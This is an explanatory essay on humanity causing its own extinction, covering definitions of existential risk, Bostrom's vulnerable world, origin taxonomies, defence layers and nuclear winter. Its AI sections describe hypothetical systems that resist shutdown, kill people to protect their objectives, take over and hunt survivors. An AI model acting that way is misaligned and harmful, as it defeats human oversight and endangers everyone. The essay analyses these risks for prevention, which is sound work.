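# Self-inflicted human extinction: destroying ourselves with technology or failing to solve a problem we could foresee

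## What it means for humanity to cause its own extinction

Human extinction is the death of all humans. Some of its possible causes, such as the impact of a large asteroid, are outside human control. Others exist only because of something humans do, such as building nuclear weapons, and these are usually called self-inflicted or anthropogenic risks. After 1945, the public began to debate whether humanity might cause its own extinction, and physicists and philosophers have worked on the question ever since.

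The claim has two halves. Humanity could destroy itself by what it does with powerful technologies, and it could also do so by leaving unsolved a danger that it could foresee. Set out as an argument, it runs:

1. Humans now have, or will have, means that could kill everyone.
2. Someone could use those means, or they could escape control.
3. People can foresee some fatal dangers and avert them.
4. To fail to avert such a danger is also a way of destroying ourselves.
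5. So humanity could bring about its own extinction, either by what it does or by what it leaves undone.

The two halves need different kinds of support. Evidence from physics, biology and politics can help establish whether a weapon could kill everyone and whether someone might use it. Whether a failure to act amounts to self-destruction is partly a question about responsibility, which no measurement will settle. A reader can accept that a nuclear war might kill everyone and still deny that people who stood by while a comet approached had destroyed themselves. The conclusion also concerns only what could happen, since none of the five lines shows that extinction is likely.

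The word "could" has two readings. A technology could kill everyone in the sense that it has the physical power to do so, or in the sense that nobody can yet rule it out. The first test of an atomic bomb, in July 1945, was a danger only in the second sense. Some of the bomb's builders had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere in a runaway chain reaction, which physicists now know to be impossible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, nevertheless counts the test as the first man-made existential risk, because people have to base decisions on the best estimate they have at the time, and that estimate was not zero. His reading is useful for making decisions, but the less people understand a technology, the more easily it qualifies, so some of the dangers on the list will probably turn out never to have existed.

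Use and loss of control are also harder to separate than the second premise suggests. No state wants an accidental nuclear war, yet states that keep large arsenals on hair-trigger alert run a significant risk of one. Bostrom notes that a government may make its control systems risky on purpose to make its threats more forceful. Dangerous results can also occur without hostile intent. Australian researchers trying to develop a contraceptive virus for pest mice produced a strain of mousepox with 100% mortality, which also killed half of the vaccinated mice. The strain does not affect humans.

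### The terms

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example | Species-level example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | The death of all humans, with none left to recover | A family line ends when its last member dies childless | A war or a disease leaves nobody alive |
| Existential risk | A risk of extinction, or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential | For one person: a risk of death or of permanent, severe brain injury | A dictatorship might take over the whole world for good |
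| Natural risk | A risk whose trigger lies outside human control | Lightning may strike a house | A large asteroid may hit the Earth |
| Self-inflicted risk | A risk that exists because of something humans do, whether or not they intend the harm | A smoker may fall asleep holding a lit cigarette | Rival states may fight an all-out nuclear war |
| Act | Something done that brings the harm about | A driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist | A terrorist releases an engineered virus |
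| Omission | A failure to do something that was possible and would have prevented the harm | A landlord never fits a smoke alarm, and a tenant dies in a fire | Astronomers see an asteroid coming in time, and nobody diverts it |

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) finds two difficulties with the term "extinction". First, humanity will die out eventually whatever it does, if only because the universe will run down, so only premature extinction matters for decisions. Second, if humans evolved into another species, or were replaced by successors with the same intelligence and capacity for well-being, that need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. The best definition she finds along these lines is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. If sentient machines outlived every human, that would be human extinction by the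 definition in the table, but not a catastrophe by hers.

Existential risk is a wider notion than extinction. Bostrom sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is a personal, endurable loss, a fatal crash is personal and terminal, and a genocide is terminal for the people it destroys but local in scope. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of that definition covers disasters with survivors. Greaves's examples are a war or pandemic that leaves a small remnant at subsistence level for good, a permanent totalitarian regime, and a change of climate that permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support. An argument or a published probability about existential risk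 therefore does not automatically apply to extinction.

Some critics think Bostrom set the threshold too high. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that it relegates the worst episodes of historical violence to a lesser category. This objection has force against using the grid to rank what deserves attention. It has less force against using the grid to decide whether something could end the species, because that question requires a high threshold.

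Disease is the hardest risk to classify as natural or self-inflicted. A virus may arise without human help, but Bostrom points out that travel, the food trade and city life have made it easier for a new infection to reach a large part of the world's population. The philosopher Toby Ord's table of risks, which appears in Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, lists "naturally" arising pandemics (quotation marks in the original) among the man-made risks.

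A danger's origin determines whether it is natural, and what people do about it determines whether there has been an act or an omission, so every combination is possible. An approaching asteroid is a natural danger, but Bostrom thinks that people who detected it in time would have a good chance of diverting it with a nuclear charge. If they did nothing, they would die of a natural cause and of their own omission. If the same asteroid had struck in 1500, there would have been no omission, because nobody then could have seen it coming or stopped it. A self-inflicted danger can also do its harm through an omission. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of buried nuclear waste, so radiation leaks and kills and injures thousands of people two centuries later. Humans made the waste, but the technician contributed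 by failing to check it. A traveller who carries a naturally arising virus to another continent spreads a natural danger by an act.

### Where the idea came from

People imagined the end of the world long before they imagined extinction. Thomas Moynihan, a historian of the idea, argues that a religious apocalypse is close to the opposite of extinction, because a deity causes it for a reason and conscious life usually continues elsewhere. Extinction would serve no plan, and the universe would carry on without us. According to Hear This Idea's summary of his account, leading thinkers well into the eighteenth century believed that nothing valuable could vanish from the universe, so they could hardly conceive of extinction. Lord Byron later pictured men hurling mountains at a comet to save the Earth, an image that already implies it may be up to humanity to avert a natural danger.

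After 1945 the danger had a human source. In *The Fate of the Earth*, the American writer Jonathan Schell (1982) argued that extinction had been on the world's political agenda since the first nuclear detonation, well before the large arsenals existed. He wrote that thoughtful people everywhere saw at once that a nuclear arms race would sooner or later put the species at risk, and that such a race would probably come without international agreements. Schell had 37 years of hindsight, but if he was right, the nuclear danger belongs under both halves of the claim, because people built it and also foresaw it and failed to prevent it.

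The first famous collective warning, *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), grew out of "Man's Peril", a BBC broadcast that the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave on 23 December 1954 and that McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* describes. The manifesto appeared on 9 July 1955 with eleven signatories, all but two of them Nobel laureates, according to McMaster University's *I am gladly willing to sign your excellent statement*. It led to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists have met since 1957 to discuss weapons and world affairs. The signatories distinguished, as later writers did, between a disaster humanity could recover from and one that could end it. If a war destroyed London, New York and Moscow, the world might recover within a few centuries, but a war with many hydrogen bombs "might quite possibly put an end to the human race". They stressed that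 no expert called this certain. They also thought that banning the bombs alone would fail, because both sides would start making them again once war broke out, so they asked governments to give up war itself.

The *Manifesto* added scientific authority but no calculation. It relied on radioactive fallout, which the 1954 test at Bikini had shown to spread much further than anyone had supposed. Later estimates of the harm from fallout were lower. Schell reports a 1975 estimate by the US National Academy of Sciences that worldwide fallout from a 10,000-megaton war would raise the death rate from cancer by two per cent, excluding the effects of the much heavier fallout on the countries under attack.

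Schell therefore turned mainly to the ozone layer, which shields life on land from ultraviolet light. The same 1975 study estimated the loss of ozone at 30 to 70 per cent in the Northern Hemisphere and 20 to 40 per cent in the Southern. Schell was writing just before the first papers on nuclear winter. He listed several reasons for thinking that humanity would survive, and allowed that extinction might be unlikely. But he argued that nobody could find out by experiment, because there is only one Earth, and that governments which ignored the danger would do so knowing that it might be real.

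He then made the much stronger claim that people must treat a mere possibility of extinction exactly as they would treat a certainty, because the loss would be infinite and a fraction of infinity is still infinity. This argument fails because, if every chance of an infinite loss weighs the same, a risk of one in ten is no worse than a risk of one in a billion. It cannot even favour disarmament over an arms race, since disarmament also carries some remote chance of ending in disaster. The weaker claim that a small probability of extinction may deserve a great deal of attention still holds, and is more useful.

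Two other ideas of Schell's have lasted better. He imagined a council with the power to destroy all nuclear weapons, then the factories that make them, then the factories that make those factories, and finally the blueprints. People could rebuild everything within a few decades at most, because the danger lies in knowledge of physics that they cannot unlearn. He also distinguished two losses that extinction would combine, the deaths of the living and the loss of all future generations, which he called a "second death". A nuclear war could kill billions but leave a few million survivors on a habitable Earth. A substance that sterilised everyone and did no other harm would end the species without shortening anyone's life. Van Munster and Sylvest, who have reappraised his work, write that he came to see extinction as a defining feature of the nuclear age.

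Two years later, Parfit (1984) drew the same distinction in *Reasons and Persons* by asking readers to rank peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. They are right if only deaths count, since with eight billion people alive, the first war would kill about 7.9 billion and the second about 80 million more. Parfit held that the difference between the two wars is very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so the survivors of the lesser war might still have nearly all of human history ahead of them. He expected two groups with little else in common to agree. Classical utilitarians would count the lost future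 happiness, while others, who see little value in a mere sum of happiness, would mourn the sciences, the arts and the progress towards a just world that the future might have held.

The comparison assumes that the surviving one per cent recover. If they don't, the gap between the two wars shrinks. It also assumes that a future which never arrives is a loss, which philosophers still dispute. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, sets out the antinatalist position, on which it is morally better for humans to go extinct than to survive for a very long time, even if all the additional people would have been happy. Greaves mentions less sweeping grounds for doubt: moral theories that ask only whether an outcome is worse for somebody, theories that put relieving suffering far ahead of happiness, and the harm humans do to other animals. These doubts don't affect the argument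 in the five lines above, which is about whether humanity could end itself, but they matter a great deal for how much people should give up to prevent extinction.

By the end of the century, writers on human extinction were considering more than nuclear war. The philosopher John Leslie examined a range of threats to the species in his book *The End of the World* (1996). In his 2002 paper, Bostrom still found surprisingly little systematic work on such threats. He added the definition and the grid described above, and he put nuclear war in a single category with engineered viruses, badly programmed superintelligence, experiments in particle physics and asteroids. He treated them together because people can't learn to manage them by trial and error, as they have with car accidents, epidemics and even world wars. Extinction would leave no one to try again. He ranked the sudden disasters roughly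 by how likely he thought they were to end intelligent life, with the deliberate misuse of self-replicating nanotechnology first, nuclear war second and superintelligence fourth. He offered the order only as a basis for discussion, which was wise, since Ord's later table has no line for nanotechnology and its largest entry is artificial intelligence whose goals do not match those of humans.

### What a judge of the claim has to settle

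The claim is too general to accept or reject as a whole. Determining whether it holds for a particular threat requires answering seven questions in order, because a mistake in an early answer makes the later ones unreliable.

1. Who or what causes the threat, and what did the people involved know?
2. Could it kill everyone, down to the last isolated group? A threat that could not may still be terrible, but it is not a threat of extinction.
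3. Could people recognise the danger early enough to act, and was there anything they could do that would have worked?
4. How probable is the disaster, and how much of that probability do humans themselves create?
5. Who is responsible, and does a failure to prevent the harm count as much as causing it?
6. If a protection against one danger could itself destroy humanity, should anyone build it?
7. If a technology promises great benefits and might also kill everyone, should its developers go ahead, delay or refrain? Advanced AI is where this question now presses hardest.

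## Sorting a threat by who causes it and what they knew

A nuclear war could start because an early-warning system malfunctions, or because a government decides to use its weapons in an escalating conflict. The destruction might be the same, but better sensors would help only against the malfunction. Sorting threats by origin is useful because different origins can call for different defences. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) builds a classification on this basis. It starts from the observation that people tend to notice and discourage activities that harm them. A process that threatens everyone must therefore either need hardly any help from people or somehow get past this caution. The paper's classes describe how it could do so.

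### Seven kinds of origin

The classification depends on how many people it takes to trigger the harm, and on what those people knew and wanted. If the harm can happen without anyone triggering it, the risk is natural. Otherwise it takes either a few people, meaning an individual, a company or a military unit, or many people, meaning something like the population of a major power or the whole world. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues put the boundary between few and many at around one hundred thousand or one million people. They admit that it is blurred, but think many plausible risks fall clearly on one side or the other. They treat knowledge and intention as a single scale, from ignorance through awareness to intent, because nobody can intend a harm without being aware that it is possible.

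| Class | People needed to trigger it | What they knew and wanted | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | None | Does not apply | A large asteroid hits the Earth |
| Unseen | Few | They did not foresee the harm | A physics experiment starts a destructive process that its designers had not thought of |
| Accident | Few | They foresaw the harm but did not intend it | An engineered pathogen escapes from a laboratory despite its precautions |
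| Malicious | Few | They intended harm | Terrorists release an engineered virus |
| Latent | Many | They did not foresee the harm | Industries everywhere use a substance whose deadly effects appear only decades later |
| Commons | Many | They foresaw the harm but did not intend it | Countries go on emitting greenhouse gases because each leaves the cuts to others |
| Conflict | Many | They intended harm | A conventional war between major powers turns nuclear |

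A malicious risk requires only that someone wants to do damage. Terrorists who released a virus to kill a city would belong in this class if it killed everyone, even though they never wanted extinction. In a war, the harm is usually a means to some other end. Wars resemble commons risks because the parties fail to reach outcomes that would be better for everybody.

Each class calls for different preventive work. Astronomers can search for asteroids, and regular surveys of new technologies may uncover unseen and latent risks. Engineers can design systems that fail safely, though sometimes it is more sensible to do without an accident-prone technology. Commons and conflict risks need cooperation, often between states, and malicious risks call for work against extremism. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that identifying an effective measure does not ensure that anyone will adopt it.

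A threat can also change class without changing physically. People burned fossil fuels for many decades before they learned that this was altering the climate, and a latent risk then became, at least in part, a commons risk. A credible warning can likewise turn an unseen risk into a possible accident. Anyone classifying a threat therefore has to specify a date and whose knowledge counts. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues go by what the people carrying out the activity know. If those people are substantially unaware of the danger, the risk has many of the features of an unseen one, even if they have suspicions or outsiders know better. This makes sense for prevention, because people who don't know about a danger need information more than safeguards. It works badly for judging whether a disaster was self-inflicted, because a developer could keep a risk in the more innocent class by avoiding the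 warnings.

### Where omissions come in

None of the seven classes covers omissions. The classification sorts risks by who creates them, because acting at the source is often the most effective way to prevent a risk. But Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make two remarks that apply to omissions.

One remark is that any explanation of how a natural risk might materialise must also explain why people failed to prevent it. The other distinguishes the people who create a risk from those who could reduce it. In principle, almost anyone could do something to reduce almost any risk. When people do too little to prevent one, the likely reason is that each party leaves the work to the others. An asteroid can therefore be natural in origin and resemble a commons risk in the way people neglect it.

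Omissions are therefore worth looking for in every class. Blame for omissions can help prevent disasters, because people take more care when they expect to answer for one. But people who fear blame also conceal what they know, which can create or worsen a risk. A government that expected to be held to account for every danger in its files would have a reason to record fewer of them.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

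Knowing about a danger does not always stop people from causing it, so Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), looks at what people stand to gain. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. None has been black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

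His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and human motives vary so widely that there are always a few people, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

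By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. This is far short of extinction, so an argument that the world is vulnerable in his sense does not show that the species is. He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

- Type-1: destruction becomes easy. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, some people would use it.
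- Type-2a: powerful actors gain by doing something devastating. Two nuclear powers might each be able to survive a war only by striking first.
- Type-2b: a great many actors each gain from a slightly damaging action, and the combined damage is devastating. His example is a much worse version of global warming.
- Type-0: a technology carries a hidden risk, and devastation follows by bad luck.

Bostrom's Type-0 class includes only cases in which the people in charge would have gone ahead even if they had been well coordinated, because they wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the costs. A similar historical case is Castle Bravo, the American hydrogen bomb test of 1954. Its designers predicted a yield of 6 megatons but got 15, because they had assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute to the reaction. Luckily, the earlier calculations about whether a nuclear explosion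 would ignite the atmosphere did not contain such an error.

The types overlap with the seven classes, though none covers natural risks. Type-1 is close to malicious risk, Type-2b to commons risk and Type-0 to unseen risk. The types also help explain when a warning would help. A warning might save people from a hidden danger, but it would not stop the apocalyptic residual, and it might not stop two rivals who fear each other more than the danger they both understand.

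For this reason Bostrom puts little trust in caution as a general remedy. He also expects little from changing people's motives. Halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether a new weapon would need one user or thousands to cause devastation. He argues that a general defence would require extremely effective policing within states and strong governance above them. As an example of such policing, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. If the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Building this system would take years, but a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond, so he discusses building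 it in advance and keeping it on standby.

The obvious objection is that these remedies are dangerous, and Bostrom makes much of that case himself. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and a world government captured by a bad ideology might never permit an alternative that would show the ideology to be wrong. A surveillance system on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism". He replies that designers could require several independent parties to consent before the system ran, and that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in a panic. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

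His low threshold for devastation makes the objection harder to answer. He chose it because he thought even a disaster well short of extinction could justify drastic measures. But a disaster that killed 15 per cent of humanity would not be an existential catastrophe if humanity recovered, whereas a permanent worldwide dictatorship would be. A society that built the Panopticon might be risking a permanent loss to avoid a temporary one.

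Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that surveillance could enlarge the group it is meant to watch, because totalitarian rule radicalises people. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel can make this psychology believable, but it isn't evidence of how common it is. Dangerous groups can also form without totalitarian rule. Aum Shinrikyo, which Bostrom names among the groups that sought nuclear and biological weapons, grew up in democratic Japan. The mechanism is still plausible, and it would weaken the case for policing even if it applied to only some of the people concerned.

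Ćirković proposes that researchers map possible technologies in advance, identify the "black balls" that could destroy civilization, and avoid developing them. This would move some risks from the unseen class into the foreseen one, which helps if someone acts on the map. But the map would also help anyone looking for a cheap and deadly technology.

### Negligence and intention

Two schemes designed for AI make distinctions that the others leave out. In *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) divide failures that nobody foresaw into accidental ones, which nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and negligent ones, which somebody could, and perhaps should, have foreseen. They call a deliberate failure malicious if the person who caused it meant to do harm and intentional if not.

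Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use "accident" for a harm that people had foreseen as a possibility, while Scott and Yampolskiy use it for one that people could not have foreseen. The second sense departs from ordinary engineering usage, in which a car crash is an accident even though everyone knows that cars crash. The two senses lead to opposite conclusions about blame, so a reader who sees a disaster described as "an accident" needs to know which one the writer means.

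Scott and Yampolskiy label a fatal Uber crash negligent. The car's software had classified a pedestrian as a false alarm, after frequent reactions to false alarms had made the ride jerky. They label a fatal Tesla crash accidental because the car had alerted its driver to take over. A carmaker arguably should expect some drivers not to respond, and Scott and Yampolskiy concede that such judgments are partly subjective. They rate preventability separately, from trivial to impossible, which makes sense because people may foresee a disaster they cannot stop or overlook one they could easily have prevented.

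*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts scenarios by intention alone. It covers omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans, so some of its scenarios could leave survivors, and it excludes extinction through infertility or falling birth rates. An omnicide is unintentional if no intent to kill lies behind it. The paper sorts the rest by who had the intent: a state, an institution, an individual or small group, or an AI system. A scenario that fits several categories goes into the earliest one on this list.

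Each category comes with an example story. In the unintentional category, robots become the main producers and consumers, solar panels on farmland bring in more money than crops, and most people starve. In the story about states, governments program drone fleets to retaliate whenever an adversary crosses a line, and the retaliation grows into a global war. In another, a robotics company under attack releases a pathogen for which only it has a vaccine, hoping to bargain for its safety. Terrorists who want to kill all humans test their plan in a simulated world until it works. In the last story, AI systems win a war, build an economy that does not need people, and harvest the survivors as raw material.

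The governments and the company in these stories did not want to exterminate humanity. Critch and Tsimerman still call both cases intentional, by analogy with the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which someone who sets out to murder one person and also kills many others has murdered them all. This classification is reasonable for prevention, because neither disaster would have happened without the original intent to kill, but it means that "intentional omnicide" can include extinctions that nobody intended.

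### One release, four answers

Suppose a company builds a powerful AI system, and its own safety staff warn that it may be impossible to control. The managers read the warnings and do not want anyone to die, but they release the system anyway. They lose control of it, and everyone dies.

Under the classification of origins, this is an accident, because a small group foresaw the harm but did not intend it. Yet Cotton-Barratt and colleagues put their own AI example, a system that rapidly improves itself and kills people to stop them interfering with its objectives, in the unseen class. They reasoned that nobody in 2020 knew of a machine-learning algorithm that could behave this way. The classification therefore depends on how specific a warning must be to count as foresight. Managers who had heard only that AI might be dangerous were arguably still ignorant of the particular harm, unlike managers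 who had a test report of the system resisting shutdown.

Bostrom's classification would depend on why the managers released it. In a note, he mentions almost this case, in which a company leading a race to build superintelligence may have to choose between launching before its system is safe and losing the lead to a rival willing to take greater risks. That is a Type-2a vulnerability, even though nobody seeks destruction. If there were no race, and all the developers acting together would still have judged the release worthwhile, the case would be closer to Type-0, though not a perfect fit, because Type-0 assumes normally responsible people and ordinary scrutiny, and these managers overrode their own safety staff.

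The release does not clearly fit any of Scott and Yampolskiy's definitions. It was not accidental or negligent, because those labels apply to failures that nobody foresaw, and it was not malicious. The managers released the system deliberately but did not intend it to fail, so "intentional" fits only if stretched to cover the unwanted results of a deliberate choice.

Critch and Tsimerman would classify the case by how the people died. If the system used up the resources that humans live on, with no intent to kill, the omnicide was unintentional. If it killed people to protect itself, the intent was the AI's. What the managers had read makes no difference in either case. This is a serious gap in a taxonomy presented as covering who, if anyone, is primarily responsible. People can share the blame for a death they didn't intend, as a zookeeper does when he leaves a tiger's cage open and the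 tiger kills someone.

The schemes disagree most about harm that people foresee and accept. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues have classes for it, whereas Critch and Tsimerman group it with harm caused in complete ignorance, although in their story of unintentional omnicide many people accept the outcome as a side effect of industrial progress. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, mentions an earlier taxonomy, based on accountability, that has a class called "willful indifference". This class is indispensable for judging whether humanity has destroyed itself. The best working procedure is to start from the seven classes, divide the unforeseen ones into accidental and negligent, and then ask what incentives the people involved had.

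Even this classification is hard to apply to disasters with no single origin. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms weaken institutions, markets and public trust until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. Some contributors might be criminals using AI for cyberattacks, others firms that ignored the social costs of their products, and others people who did not know they were doing damage. One would have to classify each contribution separately, rather than only the final shock, because the same shock would have done little harm in a sturdier society.

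### Does every extinction count as an omission?

A critic can argue that self-destruction by omission excludes nothing, so "humanity destroyed itself" would mean no more than "humanity died out". If a natural danger can kill everyone only where prevention fails, and almost anyone could do something to help prevent it, then every human extinction begins to look like an omission. An asteroid would kill us because we failed to deflect it, a new virus because we failed to develop a vaccine, and the dying Sun because we failed to move elsewhere.

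The critic is right about any account that counts the mere absence of prevention as an omission. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not commit themselves to such an account, because they ask why prevention failed, and sometimes the explanation is that nobody could have known. A real omission requires a foreseeable danger, an available remedy, and someone able to apply it. It does not require intention, since people who let a danger run its course rarely want the result.

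These conditions exclude some cases. If a burst of gamma rays struck the whole planet, the deaths would not result from an omission, because no remedy exists. Bostrom imagines the physicist Leo Szilard discovering that a nuclear bomb needs only glass, metal and a battery. Szilard sees the danger at once, but if he explains it to his colleagues he spreads the secret, and if he keeps quiet they have no reason to stop publishing. His failure to prevent the disaster is not an omission, because nothing he could do would work. But ignoring an asteroid that a space agency could have deflected in time would meet all three conditions.

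The conditions apply only to omissions, not to acts. If a physics experiment destroyed the Earth through a flaw that no reviewer could reasonably have found, humans would still have caused their own extinction by running the experiment.

A critic may argue that even if nobody could foresee a danger or stop it when it came, someone could have begun the research a century earlier. The same conditions apply to that earlier date: the omission counts as a failure only if people at the time had reason to think that neglecting the research was dangerous, and if someone could have carried it out. Sometimes both conditions hold, and the failure is real but older than it seemed; otherwise, the search for an earlier failure ends there.

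It is harder to say who counts as "someone". No individual driver can stop global warming, and one cautious company may achieve little if its rivals carry on. If the condition requires a single person who could have prevented the harm, it excludes the largest failures of cooperation. If it requires only that humanity as a whole could have done something, it is nearly always met, and the critic's complaint applies again. A reasonable middle course requires an identifiable body that could have acted, or a set of governments that could have agreed to act in time. There is a further dispute about whether a group without any such organisation can be collectively responsible at all.

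A remedy should also count as "available" only if people could have used it without running a comparable danger. Suppose a society rejects the High-tech Panopticon and later dies of an engineered virus that the system would have caught. If every technically possible remedy counted as available, that society would have destroyed itself by omission, even though it may have had good reason to fear a permanent dictatorship more than the virus. People will often disagree about which dangers are comparable.

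In the AI release, the conditions distinguish people whom the four schemes group together or ignore. The managers acted, so their responsibility does not depend on an omission. A regulator who saw the warnings and had the legal power to halt the release, but did nothing, committed an omission. A regulator who saw the same warnings but lacked that power committed no omission, unless there was still time to warn a legislature that could have granted it.

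## Testing whether a technology could kill everyone

A disaster can kill most of humanity and still leave enough people to carry on the species. Deciding whether a technology threatens extinction means asking who might set off the disaster, and then whether anything would stop it before it reached the last isolated group.

### Who would do it

The "deliberate use" of a terrible weapon covers three situations. Someone may want to kill everyone. Someone may want a much more limited result, such as victory in a war, but use means that kill everyone as a side effect. Or someone may threaten a devastating attack to deter an enemy, hoping never to carry it out.

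Very few people seem to have wanted everyone dead. Even the best-known example, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, wanted to spare its own several thousand members and kill the rest of humanity, according to *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025). The cult tried to weaponise anthrax and carried out local attacks with nerve agents. Such a plan could still cause extinction, because a few thousand people may be close to the smallest population from which the species could recover, and a cult whose plan went slightly wrong might lose those as well. Aum shows that such an aim can attract followers, but one failed cult is too little evidence to tell how many similar groups to expect or whether any of them could acquire the means.

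Limited aims are much more common than a wish to kill everyone. A government at war wants to win or at least survive, and leaders who order a nuclear strike presumably hope that some of their own people will live through it. Governments have clear motives to use such weapons, but it is uncertain whether the weapons could kill everyone.

Nuclear states practise deterrence every day. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies report requested by the US Congress, says that during the Cold War each superpower tried to build up so much destructive power that the other would never strike first, for fear of catastrophic retaliation. Such a threat deters only if the weapons are ready for use, which makes false alarms dangerous. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine a government that launches a first strike in the belief that it is retaliating, because a faulty warning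 system has convinced it that its destruction is imminent.

Real warning systems have failed in this way. On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air defence command displayed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflecting off clouds for American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the warning to be false. In both cases people caught the error before anyone launched a weapon. These incidents are a poor basis for estimating how often human checks would fail, and they are evidence only about how a war might start, not about how many people would survive it.

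### The three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, who also devised the classes of origin described earlier, ask what would have to fail before a harmful process could kill everyone. They describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response stops it from growing into a global catastrophe, meaning one that might threaten the future of civilisation. Resilience keeps the species going even after a global catastrophe. The probability that a given risk causes extinction within some period, say by 2100, is then

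*p = c × g × e*

where

- *c* is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe;
- *g* is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, given that it has started;
- *e* is the probability that it ends in extinction, given that it has become global.

Suppose, for illustration, that *c* is 0.2, *g* is 0.5 and *e* is 0.1. Then *p* is 0.01. Because *p* is the product of the three numbers, halving any one of them halves *p* to 0.005.

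Subtracting a fixed amount from one factor lowers *p* more when that factor is small. Taking 0.05 off *g* lowers *p* to 0.009, taking it off *c* lowers *p* to 0.0075, and taking it off *e* lowers *p* to 0.005, because 0.05 is a tenth of *g* but half of *e*. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask how many times they could halve each factor with the money they have. A factor close to 1 may be very hard to halve. For example, a large asteroid impact would do global damage almost at once, so the money is better spent on deflecting asteroids and securing food than on a response. Where every layer has a decent chance of working, the cheap improvements in any one layer soon run out, and a large budget does the most good when planners divide it among all three.

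The formula is correct by definition, but it is easy to misuse because *g* and *e* are conditional probabilities. Estimating *e* means imagining a world in which prevention and response have already failed, and whatever caused those failures may also weaken resilience. For example, a pandemic that brings down governments also leaves nobody to supply the shelters. Someone who guesses each of the three probabilities separately under normal conditions and multiplies them will probably get a number that is too low. The layers can also work against each other. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention traffic restrictions, which slow the spread of a disease but also slow research on a treatment.

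People's chance to respond depends on how the damage grows. An asteroid impact is large from the start. A nuclear war grows through what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call leverage, in which a few people at the top of a chain of command can multiply the damage in one step. An epidemic cascades through many small steps, which gives people more opportunities to stop it, unless it spreads before they recognise the danger.

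Resilience can fail in five ways, which matter most for separating extinction from lesser disasters.

| Type of risk | How it ends the species | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ubiquity | It is everywhere that people are or could be | A deadly toxin fills the atmosphere |
| Vector | People carry it with them | A lethal disease spreads everywhere before symptoms appear |
| Agency | Someone deliberately tries to reach everybody | An AI system hunts down the survivors |
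| Habitat | The environment can no longer support human life | Dust or soot stops people growing food for many years |
| Capability | Society loses an ability it needs for long-term survival | Civilisation collapses, never recovers, and succumbs to a later disaster |

To kill everyone, a vector must reach submarine crews, people in shelters and isolated peoples, some of whom have no outside contact for months. Shelters with their own supplies may also help people survive in a ruined habitat. They would help least against an agent that expects people to hide in them.

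### Nuclear war

In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would cool the Earth. A nuclear explosion gives off a pulse of heat that can ignite materials kilometres away, and its blast wave wrecks buildings and starts more fires. Where there is enough fuel, the fires can merge into a firestorm, with a strong column of hot air that carries soot upwards. The harm to the climate depends heavily on how high the soot goes. Rain and settling remove soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere can stay there for years, blocking sunlight and depleting ozone. Land then cools quickly, rainfall patterns change, and harvests may fail in countries that took no part in the war.

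*Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* recounts that scientists recognised this danger only in the early 1980s, decades after they began studying blast and fallout. Richard Turco and colleagues described it in *Science* at the end of 1983. A longer version had already circulated privately. According to the blogger ohomen171 (2024), the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, produced an internal report on the cooling effects in August 1983.

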